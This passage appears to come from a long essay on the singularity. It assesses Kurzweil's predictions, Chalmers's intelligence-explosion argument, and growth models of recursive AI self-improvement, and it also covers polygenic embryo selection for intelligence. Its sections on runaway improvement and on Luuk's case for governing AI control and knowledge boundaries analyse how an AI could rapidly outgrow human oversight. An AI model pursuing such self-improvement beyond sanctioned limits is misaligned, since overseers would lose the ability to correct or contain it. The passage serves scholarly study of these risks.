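
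Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing by population. If the population doubles while the number of innovations per year rises by half, the rate per person falls by a quarter, even though inventions are arriving faster. His figures are better evidence that each new idea takes more people to find than that innovation is slowing. That is still awkward for Kurzweil, because each researcher should find more as tools improve, unless the problems are getting harder at least as quickly.

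Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the harder further progress becomes, because it requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". They argued that faster computers would not produce human-level AI without a deep scientific understanding of the mind, which they didn't expect by 2045.

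Kurzweil replied that they had overestimated the complexity of the brain's design. Because the genome that guides its growth contains only about 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compression, he argued, much of the brain's structure must come from repeating simpler patterns. Myers had already objected to this argument, saying that the genome is not a blueprint and that nobody can work out the brain from it without also understanding how proteins, cells and the environment interact as a child develops.

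AI researchers largely bypassed this dispute by training the leading systems on data without first working out how the brain thinks. Allen and Greaves were wrong to treat that understanding as a requirement for capable AI, and Kurzweil was wrong to expect brain scans to supply much of the software. The complexity brake still seems to describe neuroscience and medicine well, since nobody has found such a shortcut in those fields.

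### Looking for a singularity in the economy

If technology in general were accelerating, it should show up in productivity. The economist Robert Gordon argues that American progress peaked long ago, because inventions such as electric light, running water and the car transformed life in a way that can happen only once. He measures the growth in output that economists can't explain by longer hours, better-educated workers or more equipment. That growth averaged 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970, and only 0.40% from 2004 to 2014.

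Computers improved enormously in that later period, so Gordon's figures count against the assumption that faster chips soon make everything else faster. The effect could still be delayed, since factory owners took decades to reorganize production around electric motors. The figures may also miss some of the gains, because government statisticians have trouble valuing free services such as online maps.

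William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, asked what the approach of a singularity would look like in economic data. His answer depended on how easily computing can replace other goods and workers. If people still want haircuts, houses and nursing however cheap computing becomes, the slowly improving parts of the economy will hold back the rest. If machines can easily replace workers, capital will earn a growing share of income and growth will speed up. Nordhaus therefore looked for signs such as faster growth in productivity and wages, and a rising share of income going to capital.

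Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share had risen, as the singularity hypothesis requires, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away. He circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in 2021, before companies widely used language models. It is good evidence that an economic singularity was not under way in the 2010s, but weaker evidence about 2045. The tests are useful because anyone can rerun them with new data.

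### Kurzweil's predictions as of December 2026

Kurzweil has rated his predictions more highly than some independent reviewers have. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009, they rated about half as true or mostly true. A later group judged most of the predictions for 2019 false.

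One of his failed predictions shows why the scores differ. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 computers would disappear and that glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina. A generous judge could cite smaller devices and laboratory prototypes in its favor, but most people in 2009 were still looking at a screen.

His record on AI is much better than his record on the body. Supercomputers passed 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second in 2011, about a year later than he forecast. His forecast that a $1,000 computer would reach the same speed was further off. A leading graphics card that cost $699 in 2020 managed about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second at standard precision, some 300 times too few, although the gap is smaller at the lower precision that AI programs use. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San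 Diego, people chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model and then guessed which was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass a stricter Turing test, in which each judge talks to it for two hours. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that he has several times made an even more demanding forecast, that AI will match people at every task by the same year. Both predictions have three years left. Many experts found the date absurd in 2005 and far fewer do now, so he deserves credit for it even if it turns out to be a few years too early.

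Kurzweil's predictions about the brain have mostly failed. He expected a detailed understanding of all its regions by 2025. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

Medicine has also advanced more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that such drugs would take five to ten years. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, but it works largely by making people want less food. Kurzweil's 2009 forecast of rejuvenation by 2024 also failed, and American life expectancy rose by only about a year between 2005 and 2023.

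In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeats his earlier dates of 2029 and 2045, and expects nanobots to connect brains to remote computers during the 2030s. He also thinks that around 2030 the most diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity", when medical progress adds at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. No one has yet put a working nanobot of this kind into a human brain, and today's brain implants use electrodes that surgeons have to insert.

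More's point about the wait for patient trials helps to explain the difference, since researchers can test a new program in hours. If AI keeps to Kurzweil's timetable while work on the body falls behind, powerful machines will arrive well before people can merge with them. That would weaken his argument, because the merger is his main reason for saying that humanity would continue.

### The comparison with religion

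Many critics think Kurzweil has reinvented religion. Kelly compares the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to take believers to heaven before they die. In Kurzweil's version, you only have to stay alive until the technology arrives. The philosopher John Gray wrote that the singularity "echoes apocalyptic myths" in which a great event is about to interrupt history. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* calls the movement a cult.

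Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion, gives a more careful account in *Virtual Immortality*, tracing these hopes through Christian theology, Enlightenment ideas of progress and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed evolution was heading towards a final "Omega Point". Krüger recognizes the religious elements but doesn't classify the movement as a religion. He also observes that its advocates sell the future and can go on selling it indefinitely.

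Many of Kurzweil's own statements support the comparison with religion. He thinks intelligence will spread from Earth until the universe "wakes up", and that evolution moves towards the qualities people attribute to God. He describes his childhood faith as a veneration of human creativity and the power of ideas.

None of this shows whether machines will match human intelligence by 2029. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers settled the matter by finding the radiation the theory predicted.

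Kurzweil was born in 1948 and very much wants to live to see the singularity he predicts for 2045, when he would be 97. This gives him a motive to prefer early dates, which can affect how far we should trust him. But he has published his graphs and deadlines, and anyone can check them without knowing what he hopes for.

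## David Chalmers's argument and the mathematics of runaway improvement

Kurzweil's dates depend on trends that may not continue. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers based his argument about superintelligence mainly on premises about what intelligent systems can build, and gave trends a minor role. He restated Good's intelligence explosion as a short list of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The most doubtful premise concerns how much each improvement helps with the next, a question researchers have since expressed in equations.

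### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
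3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries, give or take an extra century.

Chalmers himself said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

All four claims apply only if there is no "defeater", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build them. Chalmers deliberately defined the term this narrowly. If it covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters would be true by definition.

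Chalmers expects AI mainly because he thinks the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside Searle's doubt about whether a program could be conscious.

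Getting from AI to AI+ requires a method that people can extend. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Builders can extend a learning program by improving it or training it for longer. Chalmers also allows that people could reach AI+ by enhancing their own brains, then use their new abilities to find further enhancements. He expects this to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because biological tissue would limit how fast they could think.

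The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose engineers build the most intelligent machine they can, and it is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, the machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, intelligence would be more than 100 times its starting level.

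Chalmers accepts that the thesis could be false, since each gain in intelligence might be half the previous one, and intelligence would then level off. He answers that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on what people design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. But nobody has measured the difference between Turing and an average person on a scale that would let us call it small. Turing also drew on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers, so we can't tell from his example how much one designer's extra intelligence contributes.

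Even if some ability explodes, it might not be one that people care about. Machines could become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at science, war or making peace. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would improve together to make the result important, but he called this an open question.

Chalmers thought that if anything stopped runaway improvement, it would most likely be a choice by people or machines not to build the next system. So his argument, unlike Vinge's, allows that someone could stop the process. But when he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would probably not prevent such work, for fear that another country would do it first.

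### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses to the paper, and in 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 of them. By his count, about seven rejected the singularity outright, but only three of those examined his premises in detail.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that a series of improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit if each one is much smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that his argument counts a machine as the next in the series only if it exceeds its creator by some fixed minimum. This is a valid reply to the formal objection, but it doesn't show that each machine could make a successor that much better, which is what McDermott really doubted.

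Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a subtler problem in the argument from evolution. Intelligent life might be so unlikely that it arises on only a handful of planets in the universe. The inhabitants of those planets would still see that evolution had produced them, so our existence is poor evidence that the process is easy to repeat. Chalmers thought there were partial answers, including that octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, but he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

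Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because ordinary progress would produce the same result anyway. IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and human culture was developing as well. Chalmers replied that three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ but nothing like the gap in intelligence between a human and a mouse.

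The best challenge to the argument's form came from a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better than her colleagues may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and eventually the pupils' brains set a limit. Someone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different. A designer can change the machine's "brain", which removes the limit pupils face, but this does not show that the gains would not shrink from one generation to the next.

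Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might largely depend on it.

### Thorstad on harder ideas and slower gains

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, later took up that part of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often slows down. For example, world population once grew so quickly that a model published in 1960 implied it would be infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

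Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars companies spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but research on them became eighteen times less productive, and the industry made up for this with enormous increases in labour and money.

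The figures for chips support Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find, but they don't show that a feedback loop would fail. A doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies a chip's capacity by about 3 million. To keep up that pace, the industry needed about 18 times as much research effort at the end as at the start. Better chips did not create more human researchers, so companies had to hire them. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, a 3-million-fold improvement could have supplied the extra labour many times over. Progress can therefore speed up even while ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of researchers grows fast enough. (Chip research also needs expensive factories, which extra programmers cannot replace, so the same figures don't prove that chips would have run away.)

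Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because AI progress depends on many components and the slowest can hold back the rest. *Summary against the singularity hypothesis* compares this to the neck of a bottle, which limits how fast you can pour. Suppose AI did 90% of the research work instantly and the remaining 10% took as long as before. Research would then go ten times as fast, but making the AI still more intelligent would not speed it up further, so there would be no runaway.

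Physical limits and scarce resources would eventually stop the growth of intelligence. But this would refute Chalmers's argument only if the limit were close to human intelligence, and he thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought us near the maximum.

Thorstad's evidence that intelligence rises slowly with resources is harder to answer. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times. Nobody thinks computers became that much more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. If the ability to do AI research improves in the same way, each generation will need far more resources than the last to make the same gain.

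These objections count most against a very fast explosion. Chalmers's timetable is slower, and Thorstad's examples show how much depends on the pace. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years, which fits Chalmers's "within decades". At 2% a year, the same growth would take almost 350 years, so Chalmers would be wrong about the timing, but superintelligence would still arrive. His conclusion would fail altogether only if the gains shrank so quickly that their total stayed below the superhuman level. Thorstad's evidence supports that possibility but doesn't establish that it would happen.

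### The growth equation

Researchers often describe the feedback loop with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

*A* is some measure of AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and the constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* describes the returns. When *A* doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2<sup>*r*</sup>, so it doubles if *r* is 1, less than doubles if *r* is below 1, and more than doubles if *r* is above 1.

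Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year:

| Years | *A* if *r* = 0.8 | *A* if *r* = 1 | *A* if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest, and *A* doubles about every 17 months. When *r* is 0.8, the first doubling takes about a year and a half and the fifth takes more than two and a half years. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote at year 10. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

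In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) give a formula for the latest date at which such a process can blow up. With *A* starting at 1, it is 1/(*k*(*r* − 1)) years, or 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 in this example. Halving *k* would postpone that date to year 20, but only a change in *r* could prevent the blow-up.

Diminishing returns don't produce a ceiling in this equation either. *A* passes 100 after about six years if *r* is 1.2, nine if *r* is 1, and fifteen if *r* is 0.8. If Chalmers is right that each generation improves on the last by a constant proportion, and each takes the same time, growth is exponential. His conclusion therefore doesn't require *r* to exceed 1, but it does require the equation, or something like it, to remain accurate far beyond the human level. A real process could stall long before that point.

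The early stages would be hard to interpret, because after a year the three values of *A* in the table differ by about 5%, which is well within the error of any test of AI capability.

### When AI supplies the researchers

Economists have a standard model of how research gets harder. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed what they call semi-endogenous growth theory, in which

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

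Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles the results. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, *A* grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to population growth.

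Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, goes through what happens when AI does the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows several recent papers in letting *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software. The amount of research labour is then the computing power *C* multiplied by *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *L* with *CA* gives

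d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If computing power stays fixed, δ*C*<sup>λ</sup> is a constant, and this is the growth equation again with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Improvement runs away if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next.

For example, if β is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, *r* is 1.2. When *A* doubles, the added difficulty cuts the percentage growth rate by 29%, but the doubled labour raises it by 62%. Together, these effects increase the growth rate by about 15%. If λ were 0.3 instead, *r* would be 0.8 and growth would slow.

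Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined which case describes AI software in a 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how much algorithms had improved in response to past research effort, and concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a companion report the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for the returns to software research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both improvement that tapers off and a rapid runaway.

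Davidson and Houlden's *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, which equals λ/β in Jones's model. The exponent in the growth equation, also called *r*, is 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 under the same conditions, so the threshold is the same, but their values can differ. If β were 0.25, Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 would correspond to an exponent of 1.05, and their range would correspond to exponents from 0.85 to 1.65.

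One reason for the uncertainty is that researchers' computing power grew while algorithms improved, so some of the progress that seems to come from their ingenuity may have come from running more experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in 2025 with data from leading AI companies. They found that extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power under one set of assumptions but not under another. If extra researchers can't make up for it, a fixed stock of chips becomes the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described, however many AI researchers run on it.

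Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the threshold for runaway improvement to the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each patient infects. The effects of an improvement in AI grow from one development cycle to the next if it helps research by more than the work has become harder, and fade if it helps by less. Burtsev points out that a company can make very rapid progress below the threshold by spending heavily, and can also cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. In his model, a runaway can also end once the remaining improvements become hard enough. He presents his scenarios as illustrations, not as estimates of which side of the threshold AI research is on.

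### Why generation time matters

In the growth equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this result is peculiar to the equation. If the speed of improvement is instead proportional to *A* × log *A*, capability grows as a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

Research might work this way if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred the same formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil, though the best-known proponent of the singularity, did not expect a mathematical singularity, because he thought it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

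Ord thinks this middle case, otherwise a narrow exception, becomes the normal one once we stop treating improvement as continuous. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before that successor can start work, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

If each generation takes six months, ten years contain twenty generations. Doubling capability each generation would then raise *A* about a million-fold over the decade. If each generation instead multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, growth would be faster than exponential. *A* would still be finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations would have passed, each making a finite improvement.

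Now suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches two years:

| Generation | Finished, if each takes six months | Finished, if the time halves | Length of that generation, if the time halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 2 years | 1.875 years | about 6½ weeks |
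| 10 | 5 years | 1.998 years | about 17 hours |
| 20 | 10 years | just under 2 years | about 1 minute |

Infinitely many generations would finish within two years. There would be a singularity even if each generation added only one unit to *A*, because *A* would still grow past any limit. Ord proves that in a model of this kind a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. If the generation times don't shrink fast enough to have a finite total, there is no singularity, however large the improvements are.

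The generation time must also shrink quickly enough. If successive generations took 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, the time per generation would approach zero, but the total time would still grow without limit, and there would be no singularity.

An older argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets Ord's condition. In 1985 he imagined AI researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they make the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months, so computer speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it could happen without any rise in intelligence, and that an intelligence explosion could happen without it.

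In practice, generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the program that organizes its own work. Ord expects the gains from such a loop to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. AI might shorten these times a lot, but to match the table it would have to complete a generation in a minute, and then in less.

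Ord therefore sketches growth in several phases. Human researchers first produce exponential growth. As AI takes over the work and shortens the generation time, growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, and eventually it levels off. Burtsev also finds that delay limits the pace. If each improvement leads to another twice as large after a six-month cycle, the effects can double at most every six months, no matter how much a company spends.

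This result makes an infinite explosion much less plausible than the simple equation suggests, but it does little to rule out very fast progress. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, people would get a decade of progress each year.

His result also makes warning signs harder to interpret. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks like the start of a finite-time singularity, but capability would never become infinite if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month. Nobody can tell from a short run of data whether growth will lead to a singularity without assuming which equation applies. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether those times were getting shorter.

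### Efficiency, intelligence and harm

The equations don't specify what *A* measures. In the version based on Jones's theory, it is efficiency, so a rise in *A* means more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. It is a sort of lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent, but the equation doesn't describe what would happen if they did. Chalmers's conclusion requires an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse, and a million competent researchers would get a great deal done without any of them being that intelligent.

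Measuring intelligence directly is also difficult, because the apparent rate of improvement depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. Neither scale is obviously right. This weakens Thorstad's evidence that exponential hardware growth brings only linear gains, since some of those gains would look exponential on another reasonable scale. It also weakens the proportionality thesis, because "10% more intelligent" means nothing without a chosen scale.

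Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose *A* is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a fixed set of tasks, *A* is infinite, yet the system may be no better at anything else.

The equations also don't include harm. *A* can go to infinity in a model that assumes nothing about the machines' goals or what they can do in the world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that an AI system's effect on the world also depends on its knowledge and the actions it can take. A superintelligent system that needed a new technology to do damage would have to wait for experiments, much as More had said of drug trials.

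Luuk tested this in a toy simulation where intelligence helps an agent choose which experiment to run but can't speed up the experiment itself. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always made the best available choice needed about 95 times as long to finish. This result largely follows from the simulation's design, which leaves out the possibility that a more intelligent scientist might find a quicker test or learn more from each one. Luuk accepts that the delay protects people much less in purely digital work such as hacking. He also points out that a system with enough control can do great damage without being very intelligent. An unreliable program in charge of a power grid, for example, could cause a disaster whatever the value of *r*.

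## Embryo selection and brain implants as routes to superhuman intelligence

The growth equations apply to any minds that can improve their successors, including human ones. Parents might choose embryos genetically inclined to high intelligence, some of the children might become better geneticists, and their discoveries might make the next generation even more intelligent. Brain implants might start a similar loop among adults. Vinge thought this kind of amplification would probably be easier than building a machine mind. Geneticists can now estimate how much embryo selection would raise intelligence, and enough people have brain implants for researchers to measure the implants' effects.

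### What one round of selection could add

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Geneticists estimate the effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They can then add up the effects of the variants a person carries to get a *polygenic score*. A couple having IVF can ask for a score for each embryo, based on a few of its cells, and choose to implant the one with the highest score.

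The expected gain in IQ, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

(expected best of *n*) × 15 × √(*r*²/2)

The first term is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. *r*² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains in the population (this *r* is not the exponent in the growth equation). The formula halves *r*² because a couple's embryos are siblings, and the variance in scores among siblings is about half that among unrelated people.

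For ten embryos the first term is 1.54. If the score explains 5% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points, assuming the score works as well between siblings as between strangers. The table compares this with a far better score that explains half the variance:

| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain if the score explains 5% | Gain if the score explains 50% |
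|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 points | 24.3 points |

Selecting from more embryos brings diminishing returns, and so does improving the score used to rank them. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. With a fixed number of embryos, doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much of the variance.

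Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, checked this kind of formula against real DNA. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men to make 500 imaginary couples, then simulated the embryos each couple would have produced. Their genetic score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and choosing from five, a more typical number for one cycle of IVF, gained about 2.5.

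Researchers also tested a score for height on 28 large families whose children had already grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reported that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. The families averaged almost ten children each, so guessing would have found the tallest child in about three or four of them. The score did better than guessing, but parents who paid for a tall child would often have been disappointed. Height is also easier to predict than intelligence, since the score explained about a quarter of the variance in height.

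The uncertainty for a single child is much larger than the average gain. Karavani and colleagues calculated an optimistic case for IQ, with ten embryos, average parents and a score that explains 15% of the variance. The expected IQ was 106, but 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would still be below the population average.

IVF reduces the gain because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, modelled these losses with data from two groups of real patients and the best score available in 2016. The gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

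### Whether the score works between siblings

A polygenic score can predict differences between families for reasons that don't help anyone choose between embryos. Suppose parents who carry certain variants tend to have more education and fill their homes with books. Their children inherit the variants and also grow up among the books, so the variants' weights in the score reflect the effects of both. But a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so choosing between them changes only the genes.

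In 2019 Saskia Selzam and colleagues compared up to 2,366 pairs of non-identical twins. The scores predicted intelligence and school achievement about 60% more strongly between families than within them, and much of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the family's social and economic status. *Life without sex*, a more recent large genetic study of people who had never had sex, also notes that scores for traits linked to social status predict better between families than within them. If a score predicted three-quarters as strongly among siblings as in the general population, the 3.7 points would become about 2.8.

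Polygenic scores have improved since 2019. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that people whose scores were three standard deviations above the mean did one to two standard deviations better than average on cognitive and educational measures in adulthood. The relationship was linear, so we can apply it to the smaller differences between IVF embryos. The highest-scoring of ten embryos has a score about 1.1 standard deviations above its siblings' average. At the lower end of that range, selecting it would add about 5 IQ points, though this doesn't account for the possibility that the scores predict differences between siblings less well. The scores also predicted verbal ability better than nonverbal ability, so parents would partly be selecting for verbal skill.

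In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev calculated that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 6 IQ points. He used estimates of genetic effects from within families and assumed the best polygenic score that could be built from common variants. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by enthusiasts for genetic enhancement, gives the same figure for ten embryos, 10.5 points for 100 and 11.5 for 200, and concludes that adding embryos will not be enough to produce superbabies. The enthusiasts think a gain of 6 points is achievable, while Gusev, a sceptic, considers it the upper limit, but neither expects ordinary selection to produce a superhuman.

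No one has yet tested the predictions against the intelligence of adults selected as embryos, because the first children born after polygenic screening are still at primary school. Even for disease, where there is more data, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* warns that polygenic scores work less well among relatives and that researchers have not fully tested them in embryos.

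### Repeated selection and eggs from stem cells

One round of selection has diminishing returns, but breeders of cattle and maize get large changes by selecting again in every generation. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered doing the same with human embryos in a laboratory. A technician would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Nobody would have to be born or grow up between rounds. The philosopher Robert Sparrow calls this "in vitro eugenics" in a paper whose abstract appears in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*.

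Their upper bounds for single rounds match the right-hand column of the table because they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points in predicted IQ among a couple's embryos. For repeated selection of the best in ten, they put the gain at less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. They gave these as limits because each round leaves less variation for the next.

It is hard to say what an extra 130 points would mean, because IQ describes a person's rank among other people. About one person in 30,000 scores 160, and a score of 230 would correspond to a rank far beyond anyone who has ever lived, so no test could measure it. The polygenic scores are also based on existing people. They assume that the effects of variants add up, which works reasonably well within the normal range, but nobody knows whether it holds for a combination of variants that no human has ever had.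 Each round of mixing also weakens the statistical link between the variants included in a score and the ones that affect the brain. The real gain could therefore fall well short of the bounds, and some of the children might be ill in ways the score doesn't predict.

According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Biologists have done this in mice. In 2016 a Japanese team grew eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish and produced healthy pups. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group made eggs from the cells of male mice and produced pups with two fathers, though only seven were born from 630 embryos.

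Human cells have been more difficult to turn into eggs and sperm. By 2024 Mitinori Saitou's laboratory in Kyoto could make large numbers of precursor cells, but not mature eggs or sperm. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and induced them to discard half their chromosomes. This produced 82 eggs. About 9% of those they fertilized grew for six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Repeated selection would require doing the whole conversion reliably many times in a row. Gwern calls the idea one of the scariest on his list, but thinks it might not be feasible for decades and points out that everyone once expected human cloning too.

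*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* predicts that embryo selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years.

### Editing the genome

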